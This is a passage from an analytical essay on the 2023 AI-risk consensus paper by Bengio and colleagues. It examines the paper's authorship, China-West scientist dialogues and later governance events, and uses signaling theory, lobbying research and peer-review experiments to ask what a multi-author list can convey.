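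Strauss and colleagues then divided each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this measure, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI to the universities' 3,578, but received about 50 percent more citations. In safety research, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

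This can be true even though developers often supply a quarter or more of the authors on title pages, because a company that publishes hundreds of technical papers can also employ a few policy specialists who appear on many of the best-known policy papers. OpenAI is the most visible example. It employed most of the developer authors on the original five papers, although Strauss and colleagues credit it with only 64 papers on generative AI in over five years, compared with 969 for Google DeepMind.

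The method probably also makes companies' policy work look scarcer than it is. The language model assigned each paper a single category based on its title and abstract, so *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with 13 developer authors and recommendations for policymakers, could easily have been classified as testing. The sample has no Chinese or British universities and no policy institutes, which are the largest group on the author list of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Strauss and colleagues work for a project that campaigns for companies to disclose more about their AI products, and their conclusions call for this. This may have influenced which gaps they looked for, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

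A coalition preprint can easily be mistaken for company research. Strauss and colleagues cite *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of corporate work that considers what happens after a model's release. Under their own counting rule, only 7 of its 24 authors would be assigned to the five companies. Gillian Hadfield would be one of the seven, because the rule assigns authors to a tracked company even if they list an untracked university first.

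They also report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities they studied, although they note that researchers constantly move between the two. The arXiv data also show little such co-authorship, so the coalition preprints are again unusual.

### Safety, ethics and the authors who connect them

Some divisions in the field are by subject rather than employer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two communities that both worry about harm from AI: safety researchers, who concentrate on controlling powerful systems and on extreme risks, and ethics researchers, who study bias, accountability and harms that are already happening.

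Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They placed each paper and author on the safety side, on the ethics side or in between, according to the balance of keywords. They then drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out everyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 percent of the links were between two people on the same side.

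The split may be less sharp than that number suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, with some work touching both subjects. The published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network are consistent with every tie either falling within one side or crossing between the two, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice would make the field look more divided than counting the mixed authors as a third group would.

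A small number of people connect safety researchers with ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors, who are common in research networks, and only a little from the divide between safety and ethics.

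A few authors also appear on several of the papers. The two papers from February 2024, one on computing power and one on open models, came from separate groups. These groups do not closely match the division between safety and ethics, since both were writing about risk and regulation.

Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints, partly because they had not passed peer review and partly to avoid counting a paper twice if a conference later accepted it. Coalition preprints would also have distorted the network. A paper with four authors creates six pairs of co-authors, while the 2020 report, with 59 authors, creates 1,711. Roytburg and Miller treat each pair as a sign of active collaboration, which is reasonable for a small research team, but many of the 1,711 pairs probably never worked together.

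## What authors and observers said the list was for

Many of the consensus paper's 24 authors may never have worked closely together, but the people promoting the paper treated the combination of names as one of its main attractions. Some stressed that scientists in China and the West shared a concern, others that the authors did not work for AI companies, and a few that governments ought to act together. A signature can support one of these messages but not another. Andrew Yao's, for example, is evidence that a leading scientist in Beijing was worried, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to.

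### Why the names mattered

On the day the paper came out, TIME reported that the proposals closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. TIME saw the co-authors as endorsing what policy researchers worried about extreme risks already thought, which would mean the paper was news largely because of who had signed it.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues gave three personal reasons for working on it. The co-author said that top academic AI researchers from both the West and China had written it without industry, that it was the first detailed explanation of society-wide risks from a group of "highly credible experts", and that it was the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from calls to pause AI. All three reasons depend on who the authors were.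 The last claim holds only if "expert" means an eminent scientist rather than someone who works on policy, because *Frontier AI Regulation* had, three months earlier, set out what governments should do.

TIME first called the document an open letter, then corrected this to "paper". The mistake is understandable, since co-author Stuart Russell called it a "statement" in his comments to the magazine.

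### Independence from AI companies

Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to present clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". The word "reasonably" makes this claim weaker than the other co-author's "no participation from industry", and more consistent with the interests the authors later declared. The same article introduces Pieter Abbeel as president of the robotics company Covariant, a role the title page left out, before it mentions his professorship at Berkeley.

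Independence was a selling point partly because the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Some developers and commentators were also warning that licensing, one of the paper's proposals, would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. If OpenAI or Google staff had been among the authors, critics could have cited their involvement as proof that big firms were writing rules to shut out small ones.

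Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on companies building the largest models. Russell called it "utter nonsense on stilts". Both replies are about the policy and would be just as good or bad from a company employee, but the author list made them harder to dismiss as self-interested.

Russell returned to the theme when *Science* published the revised version. He said in a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), that the paper called for strict regulation by governments, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Twenty Western academics could have made the same point about company influence without co-authors in China.

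### Concern in China and the West

The October 2023 text does not mention China, so any message about shared concern came from the authors' names and the publicity. The Berkeley centre's announcement of the paper by Bengio and colleagues listed the authors' countries in the first sentence of its description. Oxford's release repeated the list almost word for word but ended it with "other AI powers" instead of "other countries". Oxford also claimed that this was the first time such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers dealing with advanced AI.

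Yet this publicity includes little from the authors in China. TIME names six of the 24 authors, none of them based in China, and mentions the country only as the one furthest ahead in regulating AI. Oxford's release lists all four authors in China, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao, among the notable co-authors, but the eight authors it quotes and the two it offers for interviews all work elsewhere. English-speaking readers could see that the four had signed, but not their reasons for signing. Language, time zones or caution on either side may explain the omission.

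One reader on LessWrong especially liked that Chinese and Western scientists had worked together, and was frustrated with people in the West who answered every call to slow down with "but China will get there first!" The reader thought that a race exists only if people decide it does, and that insisting China cannot cooperate could bring one about. The reader also hoped that officials in Beijing might take the risk more seriously if they heard about it from their own leading researchers.

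The four signatures weaken the "China will get there first" argument only a little. People who make that argument are usually talking about China's companies, army or leadership. They can accept that Yao is worried and still expect no restraint from any of these.

The reader also had the outdated view that there was little discussion in China of technical AI risk. Concordia AI's newsletter describes two surveys from Tianjin University, one on alignment and one on testing models, and a Chinese industry association's project on aligning AI with human values, all from the same few weeks.

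*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise meetings between American and Chinese experts, contains a fuller version of the reader's hope. Guest, Aird and Heide suggest publishing a summary after a meeting to make it common knowledge that experts in both countries are concerned. Otherwise, each side may avoid safety measures because it believes the other would not reciprocate. A jointly signed paper could plausibly help in the same way. The guide came from IAPS, a think tank where Ashwin Acharya, a co-author of the consensus paper, worked at the time, so it describes the hopes of people close to the project and is not an outside assessment.

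### Cooperation between governments

The authors themselves said least about cooperation between governments. In the October text, Bengio and colleagues ask for international governance and safety standards. They also want national institutions to be able to arrange international agreements, because countries may race one another. According to the Berkeley announcement, the experts urge "their governments" to ensure responsible development, which each author could do in their own country.

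Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto made the clearest call for cooperation, in Oxford's May 2024 release. She said that countries must make agreements that restrict AI development and use and enforce information sharing, so that they can monitor compliance. She drew comparisons with nuclear power, aviation, and nuclear and biological weapons. In the same release, Yuval Noah Harari complained that humans were fighting among themselves instead of uniting against a shared threat. Both were describing what governments ought to do, and neither suggested that the author list was evidence that governments would do it.

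The timing suggests that the authors had governments in mind. The first version appeared about a week before the Bletchley summit, and the *Science* version came out the day before the next summit, in Seoul. Russell told TIME that governments now accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do about them.

### How Chinese institutions presented the paper

Concordia AI's newsletter, which is written in English, presumably for foreign readers, stressed agreement. Its opening summary pairs the consensus paper with a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, and says that together they show agreement on the risks of the most advanced AI and on policies to reduce them. The entry on the paper has a headline about prominent Chinese experts and introduces all four before describing their arguments. It doesn't mention independence from companies.

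Tsinghua University stressed prestige in its Chinese-language announcement of the *Science* version. The announcement opens with the three Turing Award winners and Daniel Kahneman's Nobel Prize, and gives the Tsinghua posts of Yao, Zhang and Xue. The introduction omits Gao, who worked in Shanghai, and does not mention agreement between China and the West or company influence. The university's public policy school ran the announcement under news about its professors, with a headline about "our" Professor Xue Lan.

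A Chinese reader would probably have seen this as a success for Tsinghua more than as a diplomatic event. Universities everywhere publicise their staff. Oxford's release quotes its own Philip Torr first, but it also lists the authors' countries, which Tsinghua's introduction does not. The school may have thought prizes would interest its readers more, or preferred to avoid politics. Anyone who read on would still have found the warning about losing control of AI, in both Chinese and English.

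### The dialogue at Ditchley Park

The dialogue that Concordia AI paired with the paper took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the consensus paper, convened it. Their partners were CHAI (the Berkeley centre Russell heads), the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants' joint statement came out a week after the paper.

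| | Consensus paper | Ditchley Park statement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 October 2023 | 31 October 2023 |
| Names | 24 | 19 |
| Names at institutions in China | 4 | 4 |
| Spending by AI companies | At least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | At least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Oversight | Model registration, monitoring, government testing before release | Model registration, monitoring, independent audits |
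| Dangerous systems | Governments ready to pause development | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a "red line" |

The Ditchley statement is more direct about cooperation. It opens with a call for coordinated global action and asks governments to work together so that they can shut down dangerous systems. This time, two of the authors in China also commented individually. Yao said the world needed to "work together as a global community", and Zhang called on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research.

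Six people signed both documents that autumn: the four conveners, plus Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song. The documents therefore did not come from two separate groups of Chinese and Western scientists who had reached the same view. Counting each person once reduces the total from 43 names to 37, and the number at institutions in China from eight to six. Yao's second signature adds little to his first, because anyone willing to sign the paper would probably sign a similar statement a week later. The shared demand for a third of research budgets also suggests contact between the groups, since two groups working separately would be unlikely to pick the same fraction.

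The 13 people who signed only the Ditchley statement add some support from outside the paper's author list, though they were attending a meeting that four of the paper's authors had convened. Two of them were in China: Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Zeng's signature suggests that his absence from the consensus paper had little to do with a general reluctance to sign such documents alongside Western scientists.

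HongJiang Zhang's signature broadens the Chinese group but weakens the claim of independence. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as a state-funded quasi-government organisation and a leading developer of advanced AI models. Nobody on the consensus paper's author list gave a similar affiliation.

### Whom the four could speak for

The views of four senior academics, three of them at one university, are weak evidence of what people in China think about AI. Singer and colleagues judged in 2025 that even the country's new AI safety association, which has a much broader membership, held a minority position in a policy debate mostly about development and competitiveness. A defender of the paper could reply that it claimed only that experts agreed, and that nobody treats Hinton's signature as evidence of what Canadians think either.

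Observers sometimes stretch the evidence, though. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, aims to show that China is willing to coordinate. It lists remarks by Yao, Xue and Zeng alongside statements by Chinese diplomats and President Xi Jinping, who called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". Only the diplomats and Xi speak for the government. The memo also includes only encouraging statements.

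Later evidence suggests that concern extended beyond a few academics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, promising to fund safety teams and test their models rigorously. The commitments are voluntary, but they come from the kinds of company that had no part in the consensus paper.

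Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties than those from American institutions, which may limit what they can say and change how others interpret it. They don't consider this a reason to exclude these participants. They cite as a precedent the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. The Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

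The text of the consensus paper suggests that its four authors in China could sign fairly uncomfortable claims jointly, but perhaps could not have said as much on their own. All four signed a warning that AI could bring "pervasive surveillance", a sensitive subject in China, and Tsinghua's translation of the *Science* version keeps the phrase. However, the paper accuses no particular government, and the translation drops the demand for whistleblower protection. Philip Torr's remark in Oxford's release about a "totalitarian state having complete control" would have been much riskier for a professor in Beijing.

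State ties can also be useful because they give scientists access to officials. At the second dialogue, in Beijing in 2024, the participants presented their proposed red lines to senior Chinese officials. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement on FAR AI's website, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' account, and the officials may have been merely polite to distinguished visitors.

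American participants face political risks too. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse people on either side of dealing improperly with an adversary, and that officials may see the meetings as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. In the 1960s, the Johnson administration avoided contact with Pugwash because it feared political attacks. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries so that a meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. Of the consensus paper's 24 authors, 14 worked outside both the United States and China, which fits this advice.

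The same few people also keep appearing. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page about the meetings, shows that Yao signed the statements from the first three meetings and Hinton signed those from the second and third. Singer and colleagues found Xue's name on two of the three. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off between bringing the same people back, which strengthens relationships, and inviting new participants, which creates more of them. A stable group may therefore be good for trust, but outsiders learn less from its fifth statement than from its first about how widely its views are held.

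### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Yao and Xue helped build, debuted in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Xue introduced it, and Yao gave the keynote. Concordia AI lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI and two think tanks with government ties.

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people to find out how China's AI safety network came about. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted one as well. Several of them said so in June 2024 on a panel at BAAI's conference, responding to the physicist Max Tegmark. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership made an AI safety supervision system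 one of its goals. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the official institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The eventual network combined existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, while Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. The association's listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. All this fits its main role of representing China abroad. Concordia AI noted that no official had yet publicly endorsed it.

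The consensus paper may have helped a little to bring this about, but a simpler explanation is that Yao and Xue were already worried about AI, which led them to sign the paper and later to build the association. Singer and colleagues think that international meetings and publications with senior Chinese participants made AI safety a more legitimate policy topic in China, but their examples are the Bletchley summit and the one-sentence statement on extinction. They mention the consensus paper only to show how prominent Yao and Xue were.

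### The same names in 2026

Six of the consensus paper's authors had roles in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest joint publication of that year. Bengio chaired the report, Sören Mindermann advised him during the planning, and Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers. Only one of the 33 people listed as writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, worked for a Chinese organisation, so China's part was mainly advisory. Governments and international bodies also nominated a panel of experts for the report, and the printed list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

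The report makes no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus, which first appeared in 2025, covers only research priorities. Both are therefore weaker evidence of agreement about regulation than the consensus paper.

The dialogues that began at Ditchley Park still produce recommendations. The fifth was held in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) shows the same four founders in the front row of the group photograph. The declaration is mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The text published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) says that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility for coordination.

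Governments that distrust each other may find this subject easier than the ones in the 2023 statement. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to shut down its hospitals, and cooperating against such groups does not require either to slow its own companies much. But the declaration also calls for governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities, which could be costly for companies in both countries.

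Two authors of the consensus paper spoke at a meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired at the end of April 2026. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) lists the speakers as Xue, David Krueger, Zeng and Tegmark. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, shared standards and risk monitoring. Tsinghua called the meeting a "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars. Their agreement was no surprise, since all four had signed joint statements about AI risk before, but it was unusual for them to state it in the US Congress.

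Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation from Concordia AI also visited the headquarters of OpenAI, one of the companies that the consensus paper kept at a distance, and briefed its staff in October 2026. The Trump administration was then considering disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models.

Relations between the two governments have been less smooth. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that their last official talks on AI took place in May 2024, the same month *Science* published the consensus paper. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

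China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that in July that year China launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The article names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founding members, but no country in North America or Western Europe.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations before one international meeting in 2026 drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure.

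## Whether an author list can work as a signal

The people who promoted the consensus paper wanted readers to learn something from the names on it. How much readers can learn depends on how likely the same people would have been to sign if the paper's message were false, and a title page doesn't show that.

### What makes a signature informative

A costly signal is an act that informs observers because it would be too expensive or risky for someone who did not mean it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out the idea for employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. In its simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but *y* units cost a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker only *y*/2.

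Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The stronger worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so only the stronger worker gets the diploma, and employers can use it to judge ability. If employers required only 0.8 units, both workers would get the diploma and employers could not use it to tell them apart. In Macmillan's textbook version, *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, the general condition is that the net benefit of sending the signal must differ between types of sender.

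Suppose an author gains *B* from being on a paper whatever it says, through publicity or famous co-authors. Being on it has downsides *C*, such as lost time, a damaged reputation, or trouble with an employer or government. An author who believes the message also gains *V* from spreading it. A believer joins if *B* + *V* is greater than *C*, and a non-believer joins if *B* is greater than *C*. The author list separates believers from non-believers only when *C* lies between *B* and *B* + *V*. Andrew Yao already had a Turing Award and gained little prestige from appearing beside Geoffrey Hinton, so his name is somewhat better evidence of real worry than the name of a scholar who became better known through the paper.

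### A worked update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much four names should change an observer's mind. All the numbers here are invented. The observer starts by giving 30 percent to the view that concern about advanced AI is widespread among senior Chinese AI scientists. If it is, the observer thinks the organisers of a paper have a 90 percent chance of recruiting four of them. Let *b* be the chance of recruiting four if concern is not widespread. After seeing four names, the observer's probability should be

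0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *b*)

| Chance of recruiting four if concern is not widespread (*b*) | Observer's probability after seeing four names |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 5% | 89% |

In the top row the observer learns nothing, because the organisers would have found four people either way.

The choice of the row closest to the truth depends a lot on how many people the organisers could ask. Suppose "not widespread" means that one senior scientist in ten is worried enough to sign, and that each decides independently. If the organisers can approach 23 scientists, they have a 19 percent chance of finding at least four signers. If they can approach 40, the chance is 58 percent. Organisers who know in advance who is sympathetic will do better. The paper records no refusals, so a reader cannot tell whether the organisers asked five people or fifty to get four signatures.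 A reader would probably learn more from that number than from a fifth signature.

Signatures that depend on one another are weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose each independent decision to sign doubles the odds that concern is widespread. Four such decisions would raise the observer's estimate from 30 to 87 percent. But the three Tsinghua authors already worked together. If they in effect made one decision and Gao Qiqi in Shanghai made another, the estimate should rise only to 63 percent.

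### Allies and opponents

Agreement between opponents is informative for the same reason. A reader might think a plan is as likely to be good as bad. If an ally of its sponsors would endorse 95 percent of good plans and 80 percent of bad ones, the ally's endorsement raises the reader's estimate that the plan is good from 50 to only 54 percent. If a rival would endorse 40 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad ones, the rival's endorsement raises that estimate from 50 to 89 percent. It would take endorsements from about twelve independent allies to have the same effect.

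The rival has to be an opponent on the question at hand, though. The United States and China compete, but Yao and Yoshua Bengio co-convened the Ditchley Park dialogue, and they look more like allies on the dangers of AI. Someone at a Chinese company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have been closer to an opponent of the paper's demands.

The risk of signing is also hard to judge from abroad. If signing a warning about AI was risky for a professor in Beijing, the four signatures are good evidence that the signers meant it, but they suggest little official sympathy. If officials were comfortable with the message, the signatures are weaker evidence of personal conviction and slightly better evidence of what the government would tolerate. President Xi's own call for human control of AI suggests that the risk was fairly low, at least for raising the paper's central worry.

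When company staff endorse regulation, their names are a stronger signal if the regulation would hurt their employer. If licensing would favour large developers, as its critics said, an OpenAI employee might support it whether or not it was good for the public. Support from an author at a small company that would struggle with the paperwork would be stronger evidence. The note on *Frontier AI Regulation* about partial agreement weakens even that evidence, since an author may have rejected the proposal that would hurt their employer.

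Writing such papers is also part of the job for a developer's policy staff, so they give up little by doing it. A company would send a far costlier signal by delaying a profitable model after alarming test results than employees do by recommending such delays, as they did in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.

Academics risk even less by signing. A tenured professor in Toronto or Oxford may lose some reputation if the warning looks foolish later, but rarely a salary. A low-risk statement can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead, which is why independence from AI companies mattered to the paper's promoters. The statement reveals the speaker's opinion, so its value depends on how much the speaker knows. Hinton's opinion on how neural networks might develop should count for more than the opinion of another author, the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Hinton said that leaving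 Google let him speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he probably gave up more by leaving than by signing, although he was 75 and close to retirement anyway.

### Experts who advise several governments

The people on an author list may influence policy even if the list persuades nobody. In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts, who tell them what the problem is and what their country stands to lose. If members of one network advise several governments, their policies can converge even if the governments distrust one another. In an earlier study of Mediterranean pollution, Haas found that the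 strongest supporters of a joint clean-up were governments in which such a network had gained influence.

For Haas's theory, the authors' access to officials matters more than how the title page looks. Xue Lan, Gao, David Krueger and Bengio held government roles at various times, so the author list shows part of a network.

AI experts fit Haas's definition only in part. The consensus paper sets out a shared policy goal and a shared view of what could go wrong, but researchers have no settled standard for judging evidence about a loss of control that has not happened yet. It is also hard to test whether the experts influence policy. A government may choose advisers who already agree with it, in which case the network follows policy instead of shaping it. Good evidence of influence would be a ministry that changed its position after the experts arrived, preferably compared with a similar ministry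 that had no such experts and did not change.

### Whether mixed coalitions win

Political scientists have tested a related idea on lobbying. If businesses and charities that normally disagree support the same bill, a legislator may conclude that it has broad support. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) examined the years before a major federal welfare reform and argued that groups representing poor Americans make up for a lack of money by lobbying with groups unlike themselves.

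*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. On issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, coalitions with more varied members were significantly more likely to get what they wanted. On obscure issues, more varied coalitions were less successful. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure also pushes unlike partners to cooperate properly. When few people are paying attention, a mixed coalition still has to work to hold itself together but gains less from being mixed.

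The largest of these studies examined which bills committees in the US Congress take up, the stage at which most bills die. Geoff Lorenz, who summarises the work in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, used the public positions that interest groups had taken on more than 4,700 bills. Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did slightly worse than small ones, or at least no better, once other factors were held equal. Campaign contributions made almost no difference. The 2017 tax cuts passed with a group of supporters that was smaller but more varied than the opposition.

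Maraam Dwidar's work is closest to a study of multi-author policy papers because it covers documents signed by several organisations. Dwidar examined joint public comments on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. According to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

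In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, and found that varied membership and money were associated with a coalition's influence, but working in a coalition was not by itself. Dwidar reached a similar view after recording more than 1,700 coalitions for a later book, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*.

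Dwidar and Junk made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings on publicity seem to disagree. Dwidar found that coalitions in general had more influence over agencies when an issue was not prominent, while Junk found that mixed coalitions had an advantage when it was. Another possible reason is that agencies writing technical rules answer to voters less directly than politicians do. The consensus paper appeared just before the Bletchley summit, when AI was a very prominent policy issue, so Junk's finding suggests that variety would help.

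But these studies mostly measure the variety of interests, such as industries, unions and charities. A simple index of variety is the chance that two names drawn at random from a list (putting the first back before drawing the second) belong to different categories. It equals 1 minus the sum of the categories' squared shares.

| Paper | Variety by kind of employer | Variety by country |
|---|---|---|
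| 2018 report on malicious use | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Consensus paper, October 2023 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

*Frontier AI Regulation* scores 0.70 by kind of employer, the measure closest to the lobbying research. The consensus paper was one of the most international of these papers, but by that measure it was the work of a very uniform group of professors. Leaving out company staff made the authors look more independent, but also removed the kind of unlikely ally that legislators seem to notice.

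None of the lobbying studies shows that adding an unlike partner causes a win, because nobody assigned partners at random. Varied groups may join bills that are already likely to pass. But Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, notes that early studies found either no link or a negative one between using a coalition and winning. One possible reason is that groups look for partners when they expect a hard fight.

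Signals that take little effort, such as letters, are sometimes associated with success too. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found in *Interest Groups and Climate Policymaking in California, 2001-2020* that letters of support from small, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee. A letter may be informative if legislators seldom hear from the group that sent it, just as a computer scientist's name on a policy paper may be more surprising than a lobbyist's.

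### What a coalition can hide

Most of this research assumes that a coalition gives policymakers more information than its members would separately. Dodyk's draft paper challenges this assumption with a mathematical model. In the model, two groups want a policymaker to adopt a plan, and each can pay to test whether the plan is good. They can hide a test result but cannot fake one. Groups that lobby separately for competing plans have to show their evidence to win, but groups that join forces can run two tests on a shared plan and show only the better result.

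In one of Dodyk's illustrations, the plan has a 25 percent chance of being good before any tests. One favourable test raises that to 60 percent, and two raise it to 87 percent. If one test is favourable and the other unfavourable, the chance is only 33 percent, so the coalition has a motive to hide the bad result. A policymaker who is shown one favourable test, but knows that the coalition may have run two and would show any favourable one, should put the chance at 51 percent, not 60. If the alternative is weak enough, the policymaker accepts the plan anyway.

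Dodyk finds that groups behave like this when their interests differ moderately and the policymaker's alternative is weak. When the alternative is strong, the groups have to pool their evidence to win, and the policymaker benefits from the coalition.

People who write a joint paper have milder reasons to filter what they say. To get 24 people to sign, organisers normally cut claims that some of them reject, so readers see where the signers agree but not the doubts they have around those points. Brundage and colleagues told readers in 2020 that they had narrowed their report, but a short consensus text seldom explains what its authors dropped. Two competing papers, one from Beijing and one from Berkeley, might have been less impressive but would have shown more about where the scientists disagreed.

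### The same paper under two names

An experiment on peer review could separate the effect of a name from the effect of the work itself, which lobbying data cannot do. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance manuscript that two of them had written: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Both worked at Chapman University, so the affiliation did not vary with the name. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and reviewers submitted 534 reports.

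The cleanest comparison involves 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received the same manuscript, with Smith, Inoua or no one listed as the author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated specific features of the paper higher, including whether the data supported the conclusions. The data and conclusions were identical, so the name increased reviewers' trust without making the paper's claims more likely to be true.

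Some reviewers may have reasoned that a laureate's work is usually sound and given a doubtful passage the benefit of the doubt. That is sensible for a reader in a hurry, but the reviewers had agreed to check the paper themselves. The experiment also used only one manuscript and one pair of names. Smith and Inoua differ in fame, but their names may also suggest different national or ethnic backgrounds, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fame from that of perceived background. This matters for a paper whose authors include both prize-winners and foreigners.

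Names also affected who agreed to read the paper. Among people who answered the invitation, 39 percent accepted when it named Smith, 31 percent when it named nobody and 29 percent when it named Inoua. The gap between the last two could easily be chance. Reviewers who accepted despite seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who saw it only later, which offset part of the disadvantage.

Computer science shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker because it isn't experimental. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 21,535 articles from 71 conferences. Newcomers to a conference accounted for a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation.

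Having Bengio, Hinton and Yao at the top of the list probably attracted more readers to the consensus paper and made them judge it more generously. That would help its message spread, however well the names reflect opinion in China.

### Whether readers discount interested sources

People who worry about company authors assume that readers notice the company's interest and trust the work less. Medical researchers have tested this with drug trials, and the results conflict.

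In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each physician read three summaries that differed in trial quality and in funding: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or no stated source. The physicians recognised which trials were well designed, but at any level of quality they found the company-funded results less credible and were less willing to act on them.

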